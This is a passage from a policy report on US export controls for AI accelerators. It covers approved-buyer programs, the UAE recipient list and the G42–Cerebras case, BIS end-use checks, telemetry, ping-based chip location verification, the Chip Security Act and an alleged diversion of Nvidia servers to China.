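- no more than 25 percent outside the partner countries;
- no more than 7 percent in any single country outside that group;
- for US companies, no more than 50 percent outside the United States.

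For example, a US cloud company with 1,000,000,000 TPP in total, about 63,000 H200s, could have put up to 25 percent of it, or 250,000,000 TPP, outside the partner countries. It could have put only 70,000,000 TPP, about 4,400 H200s, in any one non-partner country, so it would have needed at least four to use the full 25 percent. A seller couldn't have checked a buyer's compliance from its own records, because the shares also depended on what the buyer had bought from other sellers and where it had installed all its systems.

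The security standards were also more specific than those of October 2024. Data centers had to meet the US government's requirements for its most sensitive unclassified cloud systems, and an accredited outside assessor had to attest to this every year. Server rooms could have no windows. Sites needed either round-the-clock guard patrols or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response time. Anyone who had worked for the Chinese government, military or intelligence services was ineligible for unescorted access, and people who had worked for ordinary Chinese companies needed extra vetting. The company also had to report investments from D:5 countries, except very small stakes in some listed companies.

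One duty involved the seller, because the approved company had to agree on a shipment security plan with the chip provider. The plan had to cover the chain of custody, protection against theft and an inventory on arrival. The approved company also had to report any theft, loss or tampering to BIS within 30 days. A maker that delivers and installs its own systems already does much of this.

Smaller buyers had an easier route that relied on certification. Sellers could ship to them without a license up to a yearly limit, which McPherson (2025) gives as 26,900,000 TPP per ultimate consignee across all sellers. That is about 1,700 H200s, or 106 of Cerebras's CS-3s by the dense estimate. By the advertised figure, which assumes sparsity, it is only 13 CS-3s, so using that figure could have cut a buyer's allowance of these systems by seven-eighths.

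The hypothetical order of 16,000,000 TPP would have fit under the limit, with room for five more systems that year. If the Malaysian company had then bought six from another maker, it would have exceeded the limit, and neither maker could have seen this from its own sales. Each would have relied on the buyer to disclose its purchases from the other. A buyer willing to lie could also have divided its orders among several companies. BIS could have caught the excess by adding up shipments from all sellers, but only after some of the machines had shipped.

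It is unclear how much of the data center program remains. The October 2024 version predates the AI Diffusion Rule, so rescinding that rule doesn't by itself abolish the earlier program. The November 2026 rule amends the part of the EAR that contains the VEU program, but the summary by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) doesn't announce an end to data center approvals. Morrison Foerster reports that the rule removed "most of" the diffusion rule, including several license exceptions, while keeping an exception for chip manufacturing. Most likely, a data center can still apply on roughly the October 2024 terms, without the percentages and yearly allowances. The program could then attract new applicants from Malaysia and the four other newly restricted countries, though BIS has shown no sign of promoting it.

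### How the chip factories lost their approvals

Companies that make chips in China have the longest experience of advance approval, and their experience shows how little it can protect a buyer when policy changes. When BIS restricted exports of chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022, South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix and Taiwan's TSMC already had large factories there. BIS gave them temporary permission to keep importing equipment. In 2023 it made the permission open-ended for the two Korean companies by expanding their VEU listings. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Says VEU Program Is Loophole* (2025) reports that BIS had worked closely with the South Korean government to avoid disrupting supply chains. TSMC got VEU status for its Nanjing factory in 2024.

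BIS reversed course in August 2025 and removed Samsung's and SK Hynix's Chinese operations from the list, along with a factory in Dalian still listed under Intel's name. BIS's *Commerce Closes Export Controls Loophole for Foreign-Owned Semiconductor Fabs in China* called the agency's own program a "loophole". BIS objected mainly on competitive grounds, since no US-owned factory in China had the same privilege, and didn't accuse the companies of misusing the equipment. The companies had 120 days from the notice's publication, until December 31, 2025, to get licenses. The notice didn't include TSMC, but TSMC said days later that the US government would end its approval on the same date.

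BIS said it would license what the existing factories needed to keep running, but not expansion or better technology. At the end of December, the US government gave Samsung and SK Hynix annual licenses for 2026, and TSMC announced one for Nanjing on January 1. The companies previously had open-ended approval and now have to renew their permission each year. An annual license is still much more convenient than a license for every machine, and it gives the government a fixed date to reconsider.

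SK Hynix had completed its purchase of the Dalian factory from Intel earlier in 2025, according to Export Compliance Daily, but the list still named Intel. A seller that checked only the list would have had the wrong owner. Both companies were known and trusted, but the same delay could hide a sale to an unknown or untrusted buyer.

Some approvals ended for reasons closer to the original purpose of the controls. Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation, China's largest chip foundry, was among the first five companies that BIS approved in 2007. In December 2020, BIS put it on the Entity List over concerns about its links to the Chinese military. *U.S. Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing Items, Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (Friedman and O'Casey, 2024) reports that a December 2024 rule removed three more entities from the VEU program and added 140 to the Entity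 List.

The threat of withdrawing approval would give BIS less leverage over an AI data center than it had over Samsung, unless the operator wanted to keep growing, as most do at the moment. A chip factory needs a steady supply of equipment and parts, so losing its approval hurts within months. A data center can run the accelerators it already has for years. Withdrawing its approval would stop the next delivery and perhaps some repairs, but the operator would keep the installed machines.

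### G42, China and the stake in Cerebras

The one prominent case of advance approval for a buyer of specialized AI hardware involves Cerebras's largest group of customers, which includes G42. G42's chairman is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser. The company had worked with Huawei and invested in Chinese technology firms, including ByteDance. In January 2024, Mike Gallagher, then chair of the House of Representatives' select committee on China, asked the Commerce Department to consider putting G42 on the Entity List. US officials worried that American technology could pass through G42 to Chinese companies or the Chinese military.

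G42 denied having such military ties. It said it had sold its Chinese investments and was replacing Chinese equipment. In April 2024, Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the company under an agreement that included security assurances and had the support of both governments. So within a few months, one part of the US government was hearing arguments for blacklisting G42 while others were helping it form closer ties with the United States.

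Meanwhile, G42 had agreed to buy about $335 million of Cerebras stock. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of agencies that reviews foreign investments in US businesses for security risks, examined the purchase. The review helped delay Cerebras's first attempt to go public, which it had filed for in September 2024. The two companies changed the deal so that G42 would receive non-voting shares, and Cerebras announced in March 2025 that CFIUS had cleared the deal.

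That clearance is of rather little use for judging G42 as a customer. An investment review covers what influence a foreign shareholder could have over the American company and what technology the shareholder could learn about. Taking away G42's votes addresses its influence but has no effect on who uses a CS-3 in Abu Dhabi. If anything, the investment made Cerebras less suited to be G42's main examiner, since G42, its largest customer at the time, was also becoming a shareholder.

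Cerebras could place G42's machines in California or Texas without an export license, but it needed BIS's permission to send systems to the UAE. US law generally keeps license applications confidential, so the full conditions on Cerebras's exports aren't public. The Commerce Department did announce in November 2025 that G42 could receive the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips if it met strict security and reporting requirements. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) reports that some UAE companies have built compliance systems around the physical security, cybersecurity and anti-diversion conditions of earlier authorizations.

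G42's Regulated Technology Environment is meant to keep controlled American hardware in facilities with their own access rules and monitoring. This helps a seller by giving engineers and auditors something specific to inspect. But G42 runs the system and benefits if it is judged effective, and there is little public evidence of how well it works. Its value depends mostly on how much of it US officials and independent assessors can see.

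### The approved recipients of July 2026

In July 2026, BIS moved from licensing G42's purchases to naming it as an approved recipient. Its rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), transferred the UAE from Country Group D:4 to A:5, a group of close partners. This would normally have ended most of the license requirements for AI chips, but BIS kept them for the UAE unless the ultimate consignee (the final recipient of the shipment) and all end users are on a new list.

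| In the UAE | Can it receive advanced AI systems without a license? | End date |
|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | Yes | None stated |
| G42, including G42 Cloud Technology, and Core42 | Yes | April 6, 2027 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and X.AI, with their subsidiaries | Yes | None stated |
| MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company | No, but BIS intends to review applications favorably | Not applicable |
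| State-owned corporations, and contractors or grantees of government agencies | Not through the government's approval | Not applicable |
| Other companies | No, unless BIS adds them | Not applicable |

No independent maker of specialized accelerators is on the list. Google, which designs its own TPUs, and Amazon, which also designs AI chips, are there as data center operators, because the list names companies that will receive and use hardware in the UAE. Cerebras doesn't need a listing to ship a CS-3 to G42, but it would need a listing or a license to open its own data center in Abu Dhabi and sell hosted access from it.

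This favors large cloud companies over the makers. Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle all have agreements with Cerebras and can receive its systems in the UAE without a license. Cerebras's quickest way to offer a hosted service there may be to put its hardware in a partner's building, but it also learns least about the users under that arrangement.

It is harder to tell whether the approval covers MBZUAI, Cerebras's other large customer in Abu Dhabi. The list doesn't name the university. The Abu Dhabi government created the university, but the approval for government agencies excludes state-owned corporations and grantees, and a public university could resemble an agency, a corporation or a grantee. A seller shipping to MBZUAI's own building should ask BIS or apply for a license. It shouldn't rely on G42's listing, even if G42 signed the contract, because every end user has to be on the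 list.

The list is also less precise than a VEU listing. A VEU approval names the facility, so a maker can check that its engineers are installing the machine in the approved building. This list has a column for addresses, but the entries for G42 and Core42 contain only the word "reserved", so the seller has to establish on its own whether a particular site belongs to the listed company. The July rule includes no security or reporting standards for these recipients either, although private agreements with the US government may contain some.

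New requests go through a faster process that involves fewer agencies. The Commerce Secretary decides within 30 days, after consulting the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser, and BIS tells the applicant within five more days. The Defense and Energy Departments, which have seats on the VEU committee, have no stated role in this process. BIS says it will consider the applicant's compliance record, so a new company starts at a disadvantage.

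Approval doesn't override the controls on end users and end uses in part 744 of the EAR, as the law firm Covington also stresses. Those controls now include section 744.24, so a maker still needs a license if it knows that G42 will go over the remote-access threshold for Chinese customers.

The November 2026 rule leaves a technical question about the list, which is whether the stronger chips, 3A090.a, still need a license for the UAE. Covington explains that after BIS removed the UAE from D:4, it relied on the diffusion rule's worldwide license requirement to keep these chips controlled there. BIS has now rescinded that requirement. The July rule named the UAE for the weaker 3A090.b chips, so their license requirement didn't depend on the worldwide one. BIS presumably kept equivalent wording for the stronger chips, since otherwise only the weaker ones would need a license. But neither BIS's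 summary of the November rule nor Morrison Foerster's list of affected countries mentions the UAE. A seller should check the current text of section 742.6 before relying on either the requirement or the exemption.

### What happens on April 6, 2027

G42's and Core42's approval lasts 270 days from the date the rule took effect. BIS says in the preamble that the companies must apply again if they fail to "become U.S. companies" by then, but Morgan Lewis points out that the rule doesn't define this phrase. It could mean moving the headquarters, incorporating in the United States or having American owners. The differences between these matter for G42 because its chairman is another country's national security adviser.

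The regulation is stricter than the explanation. The approval expires automatically on April 6, 2027, unless BIS gives notice otherwise, and there is no exception for a company that has become American in the meantime. A maker has to wait for BIS to publish a notice and can't decide for itself that G42 has met the condition.

Suppose the seller in the invented order also agrees to deliver eight systems to Core42 in Abu Dhabi. Under the July rule, the seller needs no license if they arrive in March 2027, but it does need one if a cooling problem delays them until May, even though the buyer and site are the same. The contract should therefore specify who bears the cost of a late delivery and let the seller cancel if BIS refuses a license. The rule doesn't require G42 to stop using systems it received in time, so the cutoff date also gives both sides a reason to ship early, which is an awkward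 incentive for a security measure to create.

An end date still has advantages, because G42 has to show that it deserves renewal and BIS can let the approval lapse without proving misconduct. The eight American companies' approval has no end date. It also covers all their subsidiaries, including any they buy later, which makes ownership changes more important to check.

Morgan Lewis expects the UAE rule to become the template for other partner countries. It also reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in July 2026 that the administration no longer planned a replacement for the diffusion rule. If so, sellers should expect a growing number of country-by-country lists instead of one worldwide program. Large companies can negotiate their way onto several lists, and makers with small legal teams will have to track how the lists differ.

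### Choosing between the three methods

The three ways of permitting a sale divide the work of screening buyers differently. In the table, "approved buyer" means the October 2024 data center program unless the entry mentions the UAE, and "buyer certification" means the diffusion rule's yearly allowance.

| | License for each sale | Approved buyer | Buyer certification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Weeks or months each time | Slow at first, then no wait | Almost no wait |
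| What the government learns | One transaction in detail | The buyer's security, customers and inventory, with updates every six months; much less from the published UAE terms | What the buyer states, plus shipment records |
| Burden on a small seller | Heavy, and repeated | Light once the buyer has approval, but the seller can't make that happen | Light, though it can't verify purchases from others |
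| Main risk afterward | The buyer changes its plans after delivery | The buyer changes while its name stays on the list | The buyer lies or splits its orders |

Speed is the most obvious difference. An executive order requires the government to decide a license application within 90 days or refer it to the president, but this period pauses while BIS waits for more information. The forms are a minor part of the burden. In the July rule, BIS estimated that submitting a license application takes 29.7 minutes, compared with 1.5 hours for using a license exception. It expected the UAE changes to eliminate about 50 applications a year and save $950. These figures leave out lawyers, site surveys and the cost of delaying a $24 million order, which are the costs a small maker would notice.

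Conditions can make individual licenses much harder for small companies. The January 2026 policy for China also requires an exporter to certify that its sale won't divert foundry capacity from chips for American users (Federal Register, 2026). Nvidia can discuss its production plans with TSMC in some detail, but a company that orders a few thousand wafers a year has little idea what else the foundry would have made with that capacity.

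Certification is the cheapest and weakest method. It gives honest buyers a clear limit, but a front company would also sign the form. It suits purchases small enough that a few bad ones would do limited harm, but when each system has 2,000,000 TPP, a buyer reaches a worrying total after very few orders.

Advance approval best suits a maker like Cerebras, which repeatedly sells expensive systems to a few customers. Thorough vetting costs little per machine when a buyer orders hundreds of millions of dollars' worth. The October 2024 version would be considerably safer than a list of names like the UAE's, because it ties approval to particular sites and requires buyers to keep disclosing who their customers are. Adding an expiry date like G42's would give BIS a regular occasion to review these disclosures.

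A license probably makes more sense for the Malaysian company's single order of eight systems. To become an approved data center, the company would need a security plan, a system for vetting staff, reports every six months and perhaps assurances from its government. The maker might offer to help with the application in the hope of later orders, but once BIS approved the company, any other maker could use the same approval to fill those orders.

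## Checking the system after delivery

A license, a place on an approved list and a signed end-use statement reflect the facts on one date, but an accelerator can run for five years or more. In that time its owner can move it to another building, take on new tenants, sell it or come under a new parent company without contacting the maker. This can happen even if the buyer was honest at the time of sale. For example, a small hosting company may lose its main customer while it still has a loan to repay, and the best offer for its machines may come from someone the seller would have refused.

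### Serial numbers and installation records

The cheapest tool is a good record made at installation. Engineers can note the serial number of every machine and processor, photograph the racks, and write down the address. If a system later turns up elsewhere, the maker can use the record to identify the company that first received it. The maker can also ask for the serial number and location whenever someone requests a repair.

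A record is useful only if someone later checks the machine against it. Labels are easy to swap, so an identifier that the maker stores in the processor and reads through software is better evidence than a label.

*Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, suggests a central chip registry for regulators. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could use a registry to see that a processor had changed hands twice, which the maker might never learn.

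### What the contract can add

The end-use statement that BIS recommends includes a promise to pass export terms on to later recipients. BIS did not suggest that the seller keep a right to check the system after delivery, so a seller that wants this right has to negotiate it.

| Clause | What the seller gains | Where it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Notice before the buyer moves a system | A current address | An owner hiding the move won't send the notice |
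| Consent before resale, with a right to match the offer | A chance to check the new owner or buy the system back | If the buyer goes bankrupt, its creditors may sell the machine anyway |
| Audit at short notice | A look at the machines, and at tenant contracts if the clause covers them | The seller has to be willing to use it on a good customer |
| A software license that doesn't pass to the next owner | A reason for that owner to contact the maker | Software already on the machine may keep running |

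US law limits the reach of resale restrictions. In *Impression Products v. Lexmark* (2017), the Supreme Court held that a company uses up its patent rights in a product by selling it, whatever restrictions the contract contains and wherever the sale takes place. The maker can sue its buyer for breaking a promise not to resell, but it can't use its patents against the next owner. Leasing avoids this because the maker still owns the system, but the maker then has to finance it, and many buyers want to own their systems.

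The notice period matters too. *Basic Problems with the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) objects to "periodic" inspections in a pending US bill because an owner who knows the date can prepare. Rehman, who has no legal background, contrasts them with nuclear inspections, which come at random or with very short notice. The right period depends on the hardware. Someone could return a few dozen borrowed cards to their racks overnight, but reinstalling a liquid-cooled system that draws 185 kilowatts would take days. Two days' notice might be short enough for large systems but too long for cards.

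### How a government end-use check works

BIS can send US officials to visit a foreign buyer in what it calls an end-use check. A visit before shipment is a pre-license check, and a visit afterward is a post-shipment verification. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (May 2026) describes the steps.

An analyst searches shipping records, license files and intelligence reports for a risky shipment and proposes a check. BIS notifies the company, its government or both, and arranges the visit with the US embassy. An export control officer posted abroad usually carries it out, but special agents or a visiting team can also do it. The officer goes to the shipment's final destination, tries to account for the goods, asks how the buyer is using them and collects evidence. For an AI system, this would mean counting the machines,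 comparing serial numbers with the shipping papers and asking who has access. The analyst then has five days to record the results and recommend a rating, and a supervisor makes the final decision.

US officials can't enter a building abroad on their own authority, so the company has to let them in. In some countries, the government also has to agree. In China, the Commerce Ministry arranges and attends the visits, which rules out surprise inspections. Under a policy BIS adopted in October 2022, if a government's obstruction delays a check for 60 days, BIS can start adding the company to its Unverified List. After another 60 days, BIS can start moving the company to the Entity List.

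The table shows how often BIS gave each of the three possible ratings in 676 checks related to Russia and Belarus in fiscal years 2022 and 2023.

| Rating | What the officer found | What should follow | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favorable | The buyer has the item and is using it as the rules allow | Nothing | 544 |
| Unfavorable | Signs of a violation, such as another user or another location | BIS adds the parties to an internal watch list and opens an investigative lead | 38 |
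| Unverified | The officer couldn't finish, perhaps because the company refused access or the item was missing | BIS adds the parties to the watch list and nominates them for the Unverified List | 94 |

Sellers can't use license exceptions to ship to a company on the Unverified List, and they need a signed statement from the company even for items that require no license. An investigation can lead to penalties or an Entity List entry. The threat of these measures, like the threat of losing an advance approval, mainly influences companies that want more American hardware.

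### How many checks there are

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal year 2025, 1,786 of them after shipment, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. Officers stationed abroad carried out about 88 percent of the checks. Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides* puts the number of these officers at 25 and reports that BIS has asked for money to have more than 65. That works out to about 65 checks per officer per year. At the same pace, 65 officers could do about 4,200 checks a year.

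These checks cover every kind of product BIS controls, so AI hardware gets only some of them. Epoch AI, a research group, cites Nvidia's disclosure that it had shipped 4 million Hopper and 3 million Blackwell GPUs by October 2025. If BIS had used all its post-shipment checks in fiscal 2025 on those GPUs, each check would have had to cover about 3,900 of them. Many of the GPUs are in the United States, and one large data center can hold far more than 3,900, so the task is less difficult than this average suggests. GPUs that resellers have scattered among many small buyers are harder to check.

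Specialized systems are much easier to cover with site visits. Cerebras's hardware sales from the start of 2024 to March 2026 come to about 340 systems, assuming a price of about $2 million each. If these were installed in groups of eight, one officer could visit all 43 sites in about eight months. Fewer visits would be needed because some of the systems never left the country.

The record in China is poor. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026), published in June, counted 642 post-shipment verifications for China and Hong Kong in fiscal years 2020 to 2024, against 9.3 million exports, or one for every 14,600 exports. BIS's system still listed 99 of the verifications as open, including 23 that BIS had never carried out. Half of the other 76 had been open for more than a year. BIS managers learned of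 the overdue checks only from the auditors. BIS had also failed to add the Chinese parties from 13 unsatisfactory checks to its watch list.

More officers would not fix all of this, because BIS could still choose the wrong buildings to visit. The May audit found that analysts searched for risky shipments in different ways: one looked back 12 months and another up to five years. They relied heavily on manual searches and spreadsheets to go through millions of records.

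### Does the owner still need the maker?

Makers of specialized systems may have a further advantage because their customers can't easily manage without them. Thousands of engineers can run and repair a GPU server, but far fewer can fix the cooling of a wafer-scale processor, and its spare parts come from one source. Software matters even more because AI developers keep changing the design of their models, and an owner without compiler updates may be unable to run new models well. In principle, a maker could withhold updates and parts until the owner shows where the machine is and who uses it.

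Congress is considering similar leverage over chipmaking equipment. According to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), the proposed MATCH Act would require companies such as the Dutch toolmaker ASML to get US permission before servicing restricted machines in China. But installed accelerators depend on their makers far less than chipmaking machines do.

There is little public evidence about AI systems because makers rarely publish their support contracts. One indirect clue is that Cerebras records hardware revenue around delivery and support revenue over time. US accounting rules generally allow this split only if the customer can benefit from the hardware without the later service, or with other resources it can readily get. Cerebras and its auditors therefore seem to think that customers can benefit from a CS-3 without continuing support. The accounts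 don't show how many owners pay for support.

Security-conscious buyers such as defense organizations often run computers on networks with no internet connection, so a maker that wants their business has to supply a system that works for long periods without contacting the maker. A dishonest buyer can then ask for the same setup. The maker could deliver updates only on physical media and tie them to particular serial numbers, so the owner would at least have to ask for each update.

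The leverage also varies between makers. Cerebras and Groq keep their compilers proprietary. Tenstorrent publishes most of its software under an open-source license, so an owner with good programmers can maintain it without the company's help. This attracts customers who fear depending on a small supplier, but Tenstorrent has less to withhold.

Other companies can also learn to do the repairs. Reuters reported in 2025 that about a dozen small firms in Shenzhen were repairing Nvidia GPUs that the United States had banned from sale to China. No similar repair trade seems to exist for wafer-scale systems, probably because there are so few of them. An owner with eight systems could still strip one for parts to keep the other seven running.

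This leverage is probably most useful against resale. A smuggler can sell a GPU to almost anyone, but a used CS-3 without software or support is worth much less, and the buyer would have to find people who know how to run it. This probably makes specialized systems less attractive to divert. The leverage is weaker against an owner who keeps the machine and rents it to a forbidden tenant, because that owner can still ask the seller for help.

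A maker may also hesitate to withdraw support, because doing so on mere suspicion could breach the contract or lose a major customer. Cerebras got 62 percent of its 2025 revenue from a single university. The maker has less choice if it knows of a violation. BIS warns that companies may not proceed with a transaction when they know that a violation has occurred or is about to occur. It adds that Americans may need a license for support work itself if they know that the work will help train AI models for Chinese companies with military-intelligence or weapons uses. A contract should therefore let the maker suspend service when export law requires it.

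### What telemetry shows

Telemetry can include a machine's power use, temperature, errors, software version and workload. If the owner allows the system to send this data to the maker, the maker can tell that the system is running, how busy it is and which network address it uses. A change from moderate daytime use to full load around the clock suggests a new job or a new tenant.

The operating data a delivered system sends to the seller doesn't reveal who the tenant is. A training run produces much the same temperatures and power draw whoever ordered it, and a network address shows only where the connection reaches the internet, which may be a relay in another country. If the data stops, the seller can't tell from that alone whether the system is switched off, behind a new firewall or being shipped elsewhere.

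Nvidia has gone furthest in turning such data into a compliance tool. In December 2025 it announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips across data centers. The software could show which country a chip is in, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026), though Nvidia wouldn't say whether the software could prevent smuggling. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia said it would require the software for "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States. Faisal reports that the software can track processors for US government audits.

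This requirement covers Nvidia's own processors. No independent maker of specialized accelerators appears to have announced a similar one. A maker that already collects telemetry from its systems could fairly easily add such a requirement to new contracts. Nvidia could also apply its policy to any products it builds with the technology it licenses from Groq.

### Measuring location by delay

US authorities have hidden tracking devices in some shipments of advanced chips, according to a Reuters report quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). A tracker can follow a crate to a warehouse, but anyone who finds it can remove it. Checking a machine that has been running for a year requires a different method. Satellite positioning works poorly indoors, and an owner can feed the receiver false signals.

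In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Tavenner interviews Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) about CSET's comparison of ways to check a system after delivery. CSET looked at inspections in person, by mail and by video, inventory software, and several ways of locating a chip automatically. Only physical inspection and ping-based location verification met all its criteria for verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability.

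In ping-based verification, a trusted server, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key that it holds internally and sends it back, and the landmark measures the round-trip time. Signals in optical fiber travel at about 200 kilometers per millisecond. Since the signal has to go both ways, the greatest possible distance is:

distance in kilometers ≤ 200 × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

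Suppose the landmark is in Singapore, about 2,600 kilometers from Shenzhen.

| Round-trip time | Greatest possible distance | Could the chip be in Shenzhen? |
|---|---|---|
| 2 milliseconds | 200 km | No |
| 8 milliseconds | 800 km | No |
| 30 milliseconds | 3,000 km | Yes, but it could also be in Malaysia on a slow connection |

An owner can delay the reply but can't make the signal travel faster than light. Even over a radio link, where signals travel about 300 kilometers per millisecond, the limit in the 8-millisecond case would rise only to 1,200 kilometers. A fast reply therefore rules out distant places, but a slow one proves very little. Using several landmarks narrows the area further, because the chip has to be within range of all of them. IAPS says the method is much less precise than satellite positioning but harder to fake.

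Checking a chip's location by network delay works worst near borders. Hanoi is about 140 kilometers from China, so a landmark there would need a reply within 1.4 milliseconds to show that a chip was on the Vietnamese side, and ordinary network equipment can take up much of that time. *The Export Control Cascade Part 2*, from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, points out that smugglers could deliberately put chips in such ambiguous areas.

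The method also depends on the secret key staying in the chip. If someone extracts it, a small computer in Johor can respond in place of a machine in Shenzhen. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel consider this a real risk when an adversary has the hardware. They propose identifying each GPU by its physical peculiarities instead, and their method recognized chips with up to 100 percent accuracy in small tests.

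Specialized accelerators present another difficulty. CSET's design uses a secure area that many newer GPUs have for protecting confidential data, but R Street notes that some export-controlled chips lack one. In some accelerator systems, an ordinary server handles the outside network connection. A key in that server would prove only the server's location, so the owner could move the accelerator and leave the server behind. To prevent this, the maker would have to tie the key to the accelerator itself, perhaps in its next chip.

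CSET simulated more than 10 million scenarios and found none in which physical inspections detected more diverted chips per dollar than pings did. Inspections may be more competitive for a company with a few hundred large systems, because it would have to spread the cost of secure software over far fewer machines than Nvidia, and its engineers may already visit many of the sites for maintenance.

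### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require some form of location check. The introduced version covered chips and computers under export control entries 3A090 and 4A090, according to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Those entries include Groq's first chip and Cerebras's CS-3, so the bill was never limited to GPUs.

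The bill leaves room for different methods. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists facility inspections, company attestations and location pings. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's March 2026 version, which Rehman quotes, gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a security mechanism on exported products. It limits the requirement to techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the date of enactment. A small maker could argue that pings aren't yet feasible on its hardware and offer on-site audits instead. The deadline looks manageable, since the checks Avellar helped compile in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* could be working in about a year.

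By July 2026, lawmakers were trying to attach the bill and two other export-control measures to the annual defense bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott endorsed the chip measures on December 3 (Political Wire, 2026, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*). Faisal describes Scott's approval as the last one needed. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century, so the measure will probably become law. However, the final text was not public as of December 4, so it was not yet clear whether the measure still covers all 3A090 and 4A090 products.

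The industry's main public objection has been that tracking might not work. In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia, a member of the association, had privately told him it could comply. Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't comment. Still, Nvidia's own new requirement makes it harder to argue that tracking is infeasible.

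The security objection is stronger. R Street warns that CSET's approach adds a network path to the part of the chip that is supposed to protect customers' data, and that attackers could also target the 39 to 500 landmark servers a worldwide system might need. A careful design could reduce the first risk by letting the secure area only sign a number, but this would still add code in a sensitive place. An attack that blocked the landmark servers would make honest owners look suspicious, so any rule should give owners time to repeat a failed check.

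Some customers fear that a chip that reports its location could also be controlled remotely. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* replies that the bill "explicitly forbids" such features, but the wording it quotes says only that nobody may read the bill as *requiring* a kill switch or a mechanism that restricts where the chip works. A maker could still add either voluntarily, and a foreign government might want a contractual promise that it won't.

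Privacy matters most to customers who bought their own machines to avoid outside monitoring. A ping reveals far less than telemetry does, little more than the system's rough location and whether it is connected. Even that may be too much for a military laboratory, and an inspection would suit it better. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) argues that location reports could also benefit owners, who could use them to prove that they haven't diverted their chips and so face fewer other checks. Whether foreign customers agree to this depends partly on whether the US government actually drops those checks.

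Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* objects that a chip's location doesn't show who is using it, which better engineering can't change. A GPU in Singapore could be serving an American company's customers or an intermediary with ties to China.

### The invented order a year later

The seller delivered all eight systems to Johor. Its contract requires the buyer to give notice before moving any of them, allows an audit on two days' notice and includes basic telemetry. A year later, two systems have stopped sending data. The buyer says it moved them to its other site in Kuala Lumpur and forgot to tell the seller.

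If the systems support pings, the seller can easily test the buyer's explanation. A landmark server in Kuala Lumpur gets signed replies from both systems in 1 millisecond, which puts them within 100 kilometers of the server. Without pings, the seller can send an engineer to read the serial numbers. Either check confirms the buyer's explanation, and the seller can then update its records and restore the data connection.

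The telemetry also shows that all eight systems have run at full load since September. The buyer's own project could explain the load, so the seller asks who the tenants are and uses its audit right to read their contracts. It finds that a Singapore company with a Chinese parent now rents seven of the systems, which total 14,000,000 TPP. The operator needed a license to rent them to that company, and the seller should get legal advice before it sends another part or update.

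Other changes would have left different traces.

| Tool | Two systems go to Shenzhen | A Chinese company's subsidiary rents seven systems | A Chinese company buys the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serial-number inspection | Finds them missing | Finds nothing | Finds nothing |
| Telemetry | Stops, or comes through a relay | May show a heavier load | Shows nothing |
| Location ping | Gets a slow reply or none | Finds nothing | Finds nothing |
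| Audit of contracts and accounts | May find the sale | Finds the tenant, if the papers are honest | Probably finds the new owner |
| New ownership search | Finds nothing | Finds the parent, if the seller has the tenant's name | Finds the new parent |
| BIS end-use check | Finds them missing | May find the tenant | May find the new owner |

The physical tools are good at finding missing machines, but the paper checks are better at finding new users and owners. A seller with a small budget could repeat the ownership search every year for almost nothing and visit sites only when something has changed.

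BIS could have required reports on tenants and access for inspectors as conditions of the Malaysian license. For a sale to Germany without a license, it could still have selected the shipment from its export records for a check. The seller's right to return and inspect the system would have depended entirely on its contract.

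## How seller checks have failed

In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three men with diverting servers that contained Nvidia GPUs to China. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* (2026) alleges that the men used false documents and a pass-through company, and staged dummy servers to mislead inspectors after delivery. If this is true, a site visit can fail even to establish whether the machines are still there.

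### Dummy servers

The indictment does not name the US manufacturer, which most observers take to be Super Micro, according to China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026). The defendants include Yih-Shyan Liaw, who co-founded the company, and Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor.

Prosecutors say a company in Southeast Asia ordered the servers, supposedly for its own use. According to CFO Dive's summary of the indictment, the servers usually went from the United States to Taiwan and then to that company, which had a logistics firm repack them in unmarked boxes for China. Gizmodo reports allegations that the company bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, and that at least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025.

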